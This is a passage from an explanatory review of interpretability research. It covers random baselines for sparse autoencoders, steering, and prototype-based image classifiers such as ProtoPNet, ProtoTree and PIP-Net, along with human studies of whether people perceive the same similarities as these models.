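The researchers then gave 100 latents from each autoencoder a fuzzing score, the automated score based on marked words. For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in smaller models.

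But the latents themselves were different. Heap et al. measured whether each latent's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many. In the randomised models, latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained model, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. A latent for the word "however" and a latent for sarcasm can get the same score if both have accurate descriptions, but only the sarcasm latent would suggest that the network had learned something interesting.

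### Why do random baselines score so well?

One explanation is that the tests are too weak. They detect some failures, since the control scored near chance. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on the interpretability test. But the tests don't measure how abstract a concept is or whether the network learned it, and they rarely detect exceptions such as the missing dogs.

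Another weakness of the detection test is that it picks the best latent from tens of thousands, some of which will track a concept such as positive reviews by luck. The editing test doesn't depend on single latents, because it trains a filter to choose which ones to change. Half of its score is for leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In the two other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we can learn almost nothing from those comparisons.

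Another explanation is that the structure comes from the text. An untrained network still gives a token the same embedding every time it appears, and random layers don't necessarily destroy that information. Heap et al. show that if data are a sum of a few sparse features, multiplying the data by a random matrix gives a sum of the same features along new directions. In their small experiments, random networks sometimes made data look sparser. The control supports this explanation, because scores fell sharply when it removed only the consistent embeddings and kept the trained weights.

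This may be a bigger problem for language than for other data. Heap et al. cite earlier work by Karvonen et al., in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Many concepts in language have their own rare words, which an autoencoder can find even in an untrained model, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, depends on the whole board.

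The partly random autoencoders may also have learned more than their name suggests. The interpretability test depends only on when a latent is active. The encoder determines that, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. The soft-frozen decoder can also learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02 to that concept.

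Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen directions have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to any particular concept. A similarity of 0.6 may be enough for a latent to be useful, but they also tried a stricter limit, which keeps each direction at a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point. Under that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of at most 0.31 to a concept at right angles to the starting point. Detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

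The frozen encoder is the fairest test of random concepts, because each latent responds to a random direction and training can adjust only its threshold. It also reduced interpretability the most, so the near tie between 0.87 and 0.90 is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it appears.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also reply that a good score for a random baseline doesn't make the trained latents wrong. A trained network may well have and use a latent for legal language, even if an untrained network would also give a describable latent for the word "plaintiff". Neither team claims otherwise. Heap et al. object to relying on average scores, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

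Another defence is that latents may be meaningful in groups even if single ones aren't. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and adjust latents one at a time, so concepts that exist only in groups would undermine the main uses of autoencoders. They also repeated the detection test with five latents at a time, and the best partly random version scored 3% to 8% lower than the fully trained autoencoder, so full training helped, but not by much.

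Better evidence would connect latents to what the network does. When Marks and colleagues chose latents by their effect on a model's answers, people rated them more interpretable than latents chosen at random. We can't get similar evidence from an untrained network, because it has no useful behaviour to explain. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder also train the three partly random versions and report the difference on every test.

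### Are more interpretable autoencoders more useful?

Many people want interpretable latents so that they can steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Adding the direction for "cake", for example, should make the model write about cake. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether autoencoders with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. It compared 90 autoencoders trained on three language models, using five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

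A language model rated the steered text on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The three ratings combined into a score from 0 to 2, which was zero if any rating was zero.

The Kendall rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and slightly negative among those with an L0 of 520 or more, but each of these groups had only 15 autoencoders.

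Steering worked poorly overall, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17. Selecting the latents that most changed how confident the model was about the next token more than doubled the average score for each model. An autoencoder's interpretability didn't predict how much it gained from this selection. The correlation was −0.069, with a confidence interval that included zero.

The paper concludes that the gap between interpretability and usefulness is widest for the latents that steer best, but its measurement doesn't quite show this. Each gain is a percentage of the autoencoder's original score, so an autoencoder that steered very badly at first could gain the most and still steer worse than the others. Comparing interpretability with the steering scores after selection would be more informative.

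A latent's interpretability score is probably only weakly related to how well it steers, because the score tests whether a description predicts when the latent is active, while steering depends on the latent's direction. Under absorption, a latent that is active only on "short" also carries "starts with S", so adding its direction changes more than its label suggests. If L0 is too low, a direction may mix many related concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is partly why steering with autoencoders often works poorly, since adding such a direction could push the model towards a token that means dog, cat, bird and fish all at once, which never appeared in training.

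## How do models tie concepts to training examples?

Sparsity limits how many latents are active at once, but each latent is still a direction in activation space, which people can't see. The other common rule of thumb is to make each concept resemble a training example, which gives people something to look at. For example, a birdwatcher couldn't interpret a list of 128 numbers but might understand the patch of a photograph that produced them.

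### Why examples should help

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people organise many everyday categories around good examples instead of definitions. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 items from six categories, such as furniture and fruit. Two categories had no attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other four had only one each, such as "you eat it" for fruit. The items that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category tended to be the ones people had rated as its best examples. For furniture, the ratings ran from chair at the top to telephone at the bottom. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* cites a later finding by Mervis and Pani that people learn a category more easily from typical examples.

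Rosch and Mervis called the clearest cases of a category its prototype. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978), Medin and Schaffer argued that people can classify things by recalling similar cases, without any summary of the category. In their theory, the evidence that a new animal is a dog is its total similarity to remembered dogs, divided by its total similarity to all remembered animals. If the similarities add up to 1.5 for dogs and 0.5 for other animals, the evidence for "dog" is 75%. This theory fitted people's answers better than prototype theories did in four experiments with shapes and drawn faces.

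Both theories suggest explaining a learned concept by showing good examples of it. But they are about similarity as people perceive it, and in Medin and Schaffer's theory that similarity also depends on what a person pays attention to. A network instead calculates similarity with a fixed formula.

### ProtoPNet

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, an image classifier with built-in comparisons to examples. ProtoPNet learned to name 200 bird species from photographs labelled only with the species. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on ProtoPNet and the research that followed it, 42 of them about images.

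ProtoPNet first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, one for each of 49 patches. It then compares every patch with 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, which are vectors of the same length. If d² is the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Ignoring ε, a squared distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1/0.1) = log 11, or about 2.40. A squared distance of 0.5 gives log(1.5/0.5) = log 3, or about 1.10, and by 10 the score has fallen to 0.10. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.

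A final layer computes each species' score as a weighted sum of these 2,000 similarities. In one example, part of a photograph had a similarity of 6.50 to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, and another part had a similarity of 4.39 to its wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 to that species' score. Similarities this high require very close matches, with squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.013.

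Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the patch vectors and the prototypes together by minimising

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost measures how close each photograph comes to the prototypes of its own species, counting only the closest pair of patch and prototype. The separation cost measures the same thing for the prototypes of other species, with a minus sign. Suppose the smallest squared distance from any patch in a photograph of a cardinal is 0.2 to a cardinal prototype and 0.6 to another species' prototype. The photograph then contributes 0.2 to the cluster cost and −0.6 to the separation cost. Training reduces both costs, which moves the photograph closer to cardinal prototypes and farther from those of other species.

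After this stage a prototype can still be any vector, so it may not correspond to any image. An earlier model used a second network to turn its prototypes into images, but these were unrealistic when the training data were natural photographs. Chen and colleagues instead replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training photograph of the same species, a step they call projection. They can then show people the region of that photograph that activates the prototype most strongly. After projection, a prototype is a single stored case, more like one of Medin and Schaffer's remembered examples than a summary of a category.

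Projection could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the top species leads the runner-up by enough. With ten prototypes per species, the lead must be at least 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, which means the network gives the top species about a million times the probability of the second. Answers with a smaller lead may also stay the same, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

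The last stage of training adjusts only the weights of the final layer. The first stage fixed these at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. In the last stage, an L1 penalty pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay".

Depending on the base network, adding prototypes changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points. The model calculates a photograph's score from its similarity to the prototypes, whereas researchers collect top-activating examples afterwards. Chen and colleagues relied only on inspection to judge whether people could understand the prototypes. They found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers.

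### ProtoTree

A person would have to look at 2,000 similarities to check a single ProtoPNet answer in full. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) reduced this number by arranging the prototypes in a decision tree, called ProtoTree. It works like the game "Guess Who?", with a series of yes/no questions such as whether the bird has a red chest.

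Each branching point has one prototype. If d is the distance from that prototype to the closest patch of a photograph, the photograph goes right with weight e^(−d) and left with the remaining weight. Squared distances of 0.1 and 0.5 give weights of 0.73 and 0.49 for going right. During training, every photograph goes both ways with these weights, and the model's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions at the ends of all the branches. After training, the model can follow only the branch with the larger weight at each point, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 points.

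A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues removed the branches that ended in near-random guesses, which left about 200. Classifying a typical photograph used only eight of these. The tree can also use the absence of a feature. It recognises a scarlet tanager, for example, by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye.

ProtoTree needs projection only once, after training. By then its prototypes are so close to training patches (0.002 away on average) that projection barely affects accuracy. ProtoTree was also more accurate than ProtoPNet, at 82.2% against 79.2%, but this may not be due to the tree, because ProtoTree's base network was larger and had already been trained on photographs of plants and animals.

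### Rewarding closeness in a finished network

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only work if researchers train the network around prototypes. In 2020, Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied a looser version of the idea to networks that had already been trained. They left the network unchanged and searched its activation space for concept vectors that preserved enough information to recover its predictions. They also added a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that rewards concepts for resembling training patches:

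R = λ₁ × (1/mK) Σₖ Σₓ φ(x)·cₖ − λ₂ × (1/(m(m−1))) Σⱼ≠ₖ cⱼ·cₖ

Here c₁ to cₘ are the concept vectors and φ(x) is the network's vector for patch x. For each concept cₖ, the inner sum covers only the K training patches most similar to it. All the vectors have length 1, so each product is a cosine similarity. The first term is the average similarity between a concept and its K nearest patches, and the second is the average similarity between different concepts.

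Suppose there are two concepts and K is 2. If the first concept has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to its nearest patches, and the second has 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.75. If the concepts have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and both λs are 1, R is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. Without the second term, all the concepts could end up in the same dense group of patches.

The regulariser is meant to allow "ostensive definition", or explaining a word by pointing at examples. This works best if the examples also resemble each other, which the formula encourages only indirectly. Two patches can each have a similarity of 0.75 to a concept but a similarity as low as 0.125 to each other.

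Yeh and colleagues looked for 70 concepts in a network that classified photographs of 50 kinds of animals. They had to remove 17 near-duplicates afterwards, so the penalty on overlap didn't fully work. The patches nearest to one of the remaining concepts showed grass, and that concept was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. They also ran small tests with people, but these compared the whole method with alternatives such as clustering, so the results don't show how much the regulariser helped.

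### Building sparse concepts out of data

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, combined closeness to training data with sparsity. In a standard sparse autoencoder, a latent's direction can point anywhere, including far from any activation that the network produces. In an archetypal sparse autoencoder, every direction has to be a weighted average of real activations:

D = WA.

Each row of A is an activation vector from the data, and each row of D is a latent's direction. The weights in each row of W are nonnegative and add up to 1, so each direction is a weighted average of activations. If the data contained only the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the direction (1.5, 0.5). No allowed weights could give (3, −1), although a standard autoencoder could learn it. The sparsity rule is the same as in a standard autoencoder, and Fel and colleagues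 used the TopK design.

With about 250 million activations, W would be far too large to train. Fel and colleagues therefore sorted the activations into 32,000 clusters and used the average of each cluster instead. They also tried a relaxed version,

D = WC + Λ,

where C contains the cluster averages and Λ allows each direction to deviate from a weighted average by a small amount, limited by a constant δ.

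On DINOv2, a large image network, the relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% for a standard TopK autoencoder. Its latents were also much closer to real data, as expected from the constraint, with a distance score of 0.06 against 0.55. A more informative test used collages of four objects from a known set. Fel and colleagues picked the best latent for each object and checked whether it was active when that object was present. Across four networks, the relaxed version was right about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for TopK. TopK's result is weaker than it looks, because a latent that was never active would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set.

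Fel and colleagues mainly wanted different training runs to find the same concepts. The relaxed version scored 0.93 for this stability, compared with 0.54 for TopK. However, in *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that the archetypal runs had all started from the same cluster averages, so their directions were identical before training began. With different random starts on one layer of a small language model, archetypal autoencoders were about twice as far apart after training as standard ones (0.35 against 0.17). Standard autoencoders that started from the cluster averages agreed with each other more than archetypal ones did, for both language and images. These experiments covered only one language-model layer and one class of photographs, but they show that a shared starting point can produce the stability without the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung don't dispute that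 the constraint ties concepts to data.

A weighted average of examples is harder to show than a single example. If a latent puts all its weight on one activation, we can display the patch that produced it. But a latent could put half its weight on a rabbit's ear and half on a car wheel, and no photograph shows the average of the two. Even a single cluster average combines nearly 8,000 activations.

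### Close in whose space?

The methods guarantee different things about a finished concept:

| Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| ProtoPNet and ProtoTree | The prototype is identical to the network's vector for one training patch |
| Yeh and colleagues' regulariser | None, because training rewards similarity to nearby patches but doesn't require it |
| Archetypal autoencoder | The direction is a weighted average of activations or cluster averages |
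| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | The direction is within δ of such an average |

These guarantees cover positions in the network's own space, not what people see. Even if a prototype exactly matches a training patch, we may not be able to tell from the patch what the concept is. A picture of a red wing could stand for redness, wings or a curved edge. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a high similarity score doesn't show whether the match was in shape, colour or texture. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), Nauta and colleagues suggest adding this information to the picture.

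Training ProtoPNet also changes the space in which the network measures closeness. Training can reduce the cluster cost by moving either the prototypes towards the patches' vectors or the vectors towards the prototypes. In an extreme case, the network could give all 49 patches of every cardinal photograph the same vector. The cluster cost would be zero, and the network could still identify every cardinal. Each cardinal prototype would exactly match a training patch, but that patch could just as well show a twig as the bird's crest.

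This is possible because a patch's vector can depend on much more of the photograph than the patch itself. Yeh and colleagues give the example of VGG-16, one of the base networks used for ProtoPNet, in which a single position in a late layer depends on a square covering more than half of the photograph. Their own method and archetypal autoencoders leave the network unchanged, so they can't create closeness in this way, but they still depend on whatever similarities the network has already learned.

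## Do people see the same similarity as the model?

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain a decision by placing part of a new photograph beside a prototype from the training data. This only helps if people can see what the two pictures have in common. Suppose the model gives a high similarity score to a bird's throat and a picture of a wing. At least three things could have gone wrong:

- The network's measure of similarity differs from a person's, so patches that look nothing alike can get a high score.
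- The display highlights the wrong place, so people aren't looking at the pixels that produced the score.
- The prototype has no content that a person could name, perhaps because it responds to several unrelated things.

These problems need different remedies, but they can all produce the same puzzling pair of pictures.

### The HIVE study

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human studies of ProtoPNet. They also tested ProtoTree and two methods that explain decisions with heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

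In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct answer, so guessing would score 25%. The last column below covers only photographs the model classified correctly.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | Correct answer picked from four |
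|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People accepted ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. Kim and colleagues report that participants were 53.6% accurate overall at telling them apart, which isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. The spread of the scores suggests the true figure could be as high as about 58%, so people may have had a slight ability to spot errors. In a second version, participants looked for the first step in the tree that they disagreed with, and were right 52.8% of the time. Participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple example tree, so confusion about decision trees doesn't explain their low accuracy.

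The agreement task measures how readily people trust a prediction that comes with an explanation. It is less informative about whether they see the same similarity as the model. If a model mistakes a crow for a grackle because both have black wings, a person who accepts the match is right that the wing patches look alike, even though the prediction is wrong.

The distinction task is a better test of similarity, especially for ProtoTree. A full tree overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions, which lead to four possible answers. For each decision, they judged whether a prototype was present in the photograph. If people were equally likely to get each decision right, a score of 33.8% means they agreed with the model about 58% of the time at each step (0.58² ≈ 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. The prototype studies left out photographs that the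 model had misclassified, so this task doesn't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the model is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was only 0.06. But the correlation could be low because the model's scores hardly varied. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example from the study in which ProtoTree's scores all lie between 0.960 and 0.993. If most of the rated matches had scores this close together, even a person whose sense of similarity matched the model's would have found it hard to rank them.

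The evidence for ProtoPNet is weaker. The rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because they gave the closest match rank 1. The reported p-values are consistent with only ten data points, and with so few, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant. The results therefore don't rule out a fair amount of agreement between people and ProtoPNet.

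Participants across all the studies rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good". Their average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

### Accepting the match and predicting the decision

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, for hiding the model's scores, and for marking patches with rectangles that often covered more than the active area. They ran studies on Mechanical Turk with six prototype models and three collections of photographs, one of birds, one of cars, and one of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. They replaced the rectangles with outlines around the most active area and tested three things separately.

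In the clarity test, people judged whether the outlined area contained relevant, identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else. They accepted 66% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, 90% of ProtoTree's and 95% of those from TesNet, a later model that pushes the prototypes of each class to be distinct. The test detects prototypes that highlight the background, but it doesn't show that people knew which property of a wing or headlight a prototype stood for.

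The similarity test took the prototypes that mattered most to the decision and paired each with the area it matched in a new photograph. People saw two such pairs at a time and could choose either one, both or neither. They accepted 43% of TesNet's pairs, 40% of ProtoPNet's and 35% of ProtoTree's. All three scores are below the 50% expected from random clicking, which means people chose "neither" more often than "both".

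In the third test, people saw the ten prototypes that responded most strongly to a photograph, each with its relative confidence and class number, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96% of the time for ProtoPNet and 49% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes can each belong to several classes.

People could predict ProtoPNet's decisions well even though they rejected most of its matches, because they didn't need to look at the birds. If seven of the ten prototypes belong to class 12 and have high confidence, class 12 is a good guess even for someone who can't see the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the full model's decision. In HIVE, where the scores were hidden and people had to compare the pictures, they picked ProtoPNet's answer out of four only 54.5% of the time. The 96% therefore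 shows only that people understand how the model adds up evidence, which they can do without understanding the evidence itself.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that a model can be accurate despite poor matches because each photograph only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones. Suppose a photograph of a fox has a squared distance of 3 to the fox prototype and 9 to the wolf prototype. ProtoPNet's formula gives similarities of 0.29 and 0.11, so the model chooses "fox" although neither match is close. The researchers saw an extreme case in TesNet, which reached about 88% accuracy on seven kinds of animals with one prototype for each, even though the prototypes looked very little like the areas they matched.

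### Similarity that changes when the picture doesn't

Human ratings show a gap between human and model similarity on ordinary photographs, but they can't show which changes to a photograph affect the network's matches. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) altered photographs in ways that people barely notice and recorded how ProtoPNet's matches changed. They argue that the explanations make sense only if ProtoPNet scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tried to create cases where ProtoPNet scored patches as similar but people wouldn't, and cases where the reverse was true.

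To make ProtoPNet match unlike things, they started with a photograph in which it had sensibly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would raise the prototype's similarity to the bird's stomach and lower its similarity to the head. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After 40 rounds of adjustment, the model matched the head prototype to the stomach, with an even higher score than before. It still named the right species, so checking only its answer would not have revealed the changed match.

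The experiment shows that ProtoPNet's design does not prevent absurd matches, but not that they are common. It used deliberately crafted noise, which can fool most image networks but rarely occurs by accident.

The other experiment is closer to what could happen in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, as if they had come from a different source. They trained ProtoPNet on the mixture, then tested it on photographs of those 100 species, both with and without compression. The two versions looked almost the same to a person, but similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed ones. The network had apparently learned to use traces of compression to identify the species.

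Here the compression carried information about the answer during training, so the result doesn't mean that compressing a photograph would confuse an ordinary ProtoPNet. More worryingly, the explanation hid the problem. A person would see one bird's head matched to another and conclude that the head mattered, with no sign that the file format mattered too. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this most dangerous in fields such as medical imaging, where people are worse at noticing that an explanation is wrong. They found that training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

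### Is the highlighted patch the right one?

People can only judge the patches they see. The standard display stretches ProtoPNet's grid of similarity scores over the photograph and highlights the area under the best match. This assumes each score depends only on the pixels beneath it, which isn't always true.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* by blacking out the pixels that a display marks as most important. If the display is right, the similarity score should fall. They compared the standard display with a random choice of pixels and with two methods, SmoothGrads and Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), that trace the score back through the network to individual pixels. The table gives their results for ProtoTree's prototypes on bird photographs. The middle column shows the average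 share of the score that remained as they blacked out up to 2% of the picture.

| Display | Share of the score remaining | Prototypes that seem to show background |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.98 | 35.4% |
| SmoothGrads | 0.91 | 8.7% |
| PRP | 0.78 | 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 0.99 | not reported |

The standard display was barely better than choosing pixels at random. It also made ProtoTree look worse than it was. More than a third of the prototypes seemed to show twigs or sky, but almost all of them depended on the bird. The problem was milder for ProtoPNet, partly because the researchers had cropped its photographs to the bird, which left less background to highlight by mistake. With the same kind of base network, the standard display left 0.39 of ProtoPNet's score and PRP left 0.31.

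A better display doesn't ensure that people see the same similarity as the model. The researchers had to black out about 7% of the picture before ProtoTree's scores fell by 80%. That area equals a square about a quarter as wide as the photograph, which can contain an eye, a beak and a throat. Xu-Darme and colleagues also say that even when a model uses the part of the picture showing the bird, its decision may not rest on anything people understand. They measured only the network's scores, so we don't know whether people would find the matches more convincing with PRP.

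These results complicate the human studies because, according to Davoodi and colleagues, HIVE used the standard rectangles. If many of ProtoTree's rectangles were in the wrong place, people would have rated the matches as poor even if the model's measure of similarity had been reasonable. The correlation of 0.06 therefore reflects both the model's measure of similarity and the way the matches were displayed. Davoodi and colleagues' outlines follow the grid of scores more closely, but they still depend on the grid lining up with the pixels. Repeating the rating task with a more faithful display would show how much of the gap between people's ratings and the model's remains.

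### Training for agreement between two views

Even a correctly located patch may have no single meaning. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with drawings of children who are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A person would expect one prototype for the sun and another for the dog. But ProtoPNet's training pulls pictures of the same class towards the same prototypes, so it could learn a single prototype that responds to both. The model would classify every drawing correctly, but anyone who looked at the prototype's examples would be puzzled to find both suns and dogs.

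PIP-Net tries to prevent this by learning similarity before it learns the classes. It makes two altered versions of each training picture, for example by changing the colours slightly, and chooses only alterations after which a person would still call the two versions similar. For every patch, the network outputs a probability for each prototype, and these add up to 1. Training then minimises

−log(z′ · z″),

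where z′ and z″ are the lists of probabilities for the same patch in the two versions. Suppose there are two prototypes, and the lists are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). Their product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which gives a penalty of 0.30. If both lists are (0.5, 0.5), they agree perfectly but the penalty is 0.69. The network therefore has to assign the patch clearly to one prototype as well as agree with itself. It could still cheat by assigning every patch in every picture to the same prototype, so a second penalty requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of pictures.

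Nauta and colleagues tested the result by measuring purity, or how often a prototype's ten best-matching image patches contain the same part of the bird, such as an eye or a wing. ResNet and ConvNeXt are two types of base network.

| Model | Base network | Purity on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, before learning the classes | ResNet | 0.29 |
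| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, before learning the classes | ConvNeXt | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.93 |

The best PIP-Net has twice the purity of ProtoPNet, but much of the difference comes from the base network. With ResNet in both models, the gain in purity is 0.19 instead of 0.47. Training for agreement between altered views of the same picture isn't enough by itself, since the ResNet version scored below ProtoPNet until it had also learned the classes. This makes sense because that training teaches the network to match a wing with an altered picture of the same wing, not with another bird's wing.

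Purity is also an imperfect measure of whether people understand a prototype, and Nauta and colleagues didn't test people. A prototype that responds to anything bright blue would score badly, although anyone could name what its matches share. One that always picks out the wing would get a perfect score even if nobody could tell which property of the wing mattered.

In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) showed people a photograph with the prototypes for the model's two most likely species, without any scores, and asked which species the model had chosen. Thirty people answered ten questions each for PIP-Net and were right 60.0% of the time. That is reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing, but if people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it only 20% of the time. A purity above 0.9 evidently doesn't mean that people can follow the model's decisions.

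Pach and colleagues' own model, LucidPPN, processes colour separately from shape and texture. It also lines up the prototypes of different species by body part, so people can compare head with head and wing with wing. People scored 67.9% with its explanations and 69.9% with those of a simpler version that lined up the parts but didn't separate colour, so the improvement over PIP-Net probably came from the easier comparison.

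A second experiment tested whether people could tell how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's decision. With pictures alone, they did no better than chance (49.5%). When they also saw separate similarity scores for colour and for shape and texture, they scored 60.9%. Even with a model designed to make colour visible, people can apparently look at a suitable example and not know which of its properties influenced the decision.

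### Other repairs

Several other repairs target the automated measures. Elhadri and colleagues describe measures of consistency (whether a prototype keeps to the same part of the object across photographs) and stability (whether its matches survive small changes to the picture). Another benchmark alters the background and records how much the prototypes' activations change, which can reveal that a model relies on pixels outside the highlighted area. Researchers have also added training penalties that improve such scores. These measures would catch some of the faults that Hoffmann and colleagues and Xu-Darme and colleagues found. But calculating them involves no human judgement, and a prototype that always responded to the same meaningless speck of texture on the wing could pass them all. Elhadri and colleagues add that the measures don't generalise well to comparisons between different models.

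Some methods use human feedback during training. In ProtoPDebug, users inspect prototypes and flag any that depend on something irrelevant, and an extra penalty stops the model from learning them again. Another method trains a reward model on people's preferences and uses it to select and retrain prototypes. As Elhadri and colleagues point out, both methods need prototypes that people can judge, and it is hard to say whether "sun or dog" is a good prototype. Feedback can also make a model less accurate if the features the model relies on don't match people's intuitions.

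*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets users split a prototype that mixes features. A user who finds both heads and wings among a PIP-Net prototype's patches sorts some of them into two groups. The method then duplicates the prototype and trains each copy to respond to one group. The rest of the network stays fixed, except for the weights that link the two copies to the classes. A program first looks for prototypes whose patches fall into separate clusters, so people don't have to inspect hundreds of prototypes.

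Michalski and colleagues asked people to judge whether prototypes were inconsistent, and then whether the new prototypes produced by splitting were consistent. They report that splitting made concepts more consistent without reducing accuracy. People's judgments of the patches are more direct evidence than a purity score, but they don't show whether people can now predict what the model will do. Splitting also can't help when all the patches show the same part and the user can't tell which property of it matters.

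For that problem, words may work better than pictures. A model that handles both images and language could caption a match "a bird's head with orange and blue colouring". Elhadri and colleagues warn that such a caption describes what the captioning model detects in the patch, which may not be what the classifier used. For example, the classifier might respond only to the shape of the beak, even though the head is orange and blue. Researchers could check the caption by changing the colours and seeing whether the similarity score falls, much as earlier work did to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues propose captions for future research and cite no test of whether they help people understand prototypes.

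### Where examples do help

Examples can still be useful. Borowski and colleagues found that example photographs can help people predict a unit's response. In HIVE, ProtoPNet's examples raised people's chance of picking the right answer from 25% to 54.5%. The participants weren't given species names, so the improvement must have come from the explanations. GradCAM's heat maps raised it to 71.2% on the same task, but the comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues adapted the task to each method.

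Examples can also expose a bad reason for a decision. Elhadri and colleagues show a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. One of its prototypes for "benign" consists of coloured patches that appear only in pictures of benign lesions and have nothing to do with the skin. People can recognise this mistake without a precise sense of similarity. A PIP-Net trained to detect fractures learned some prototypes that match the categories doctors use.

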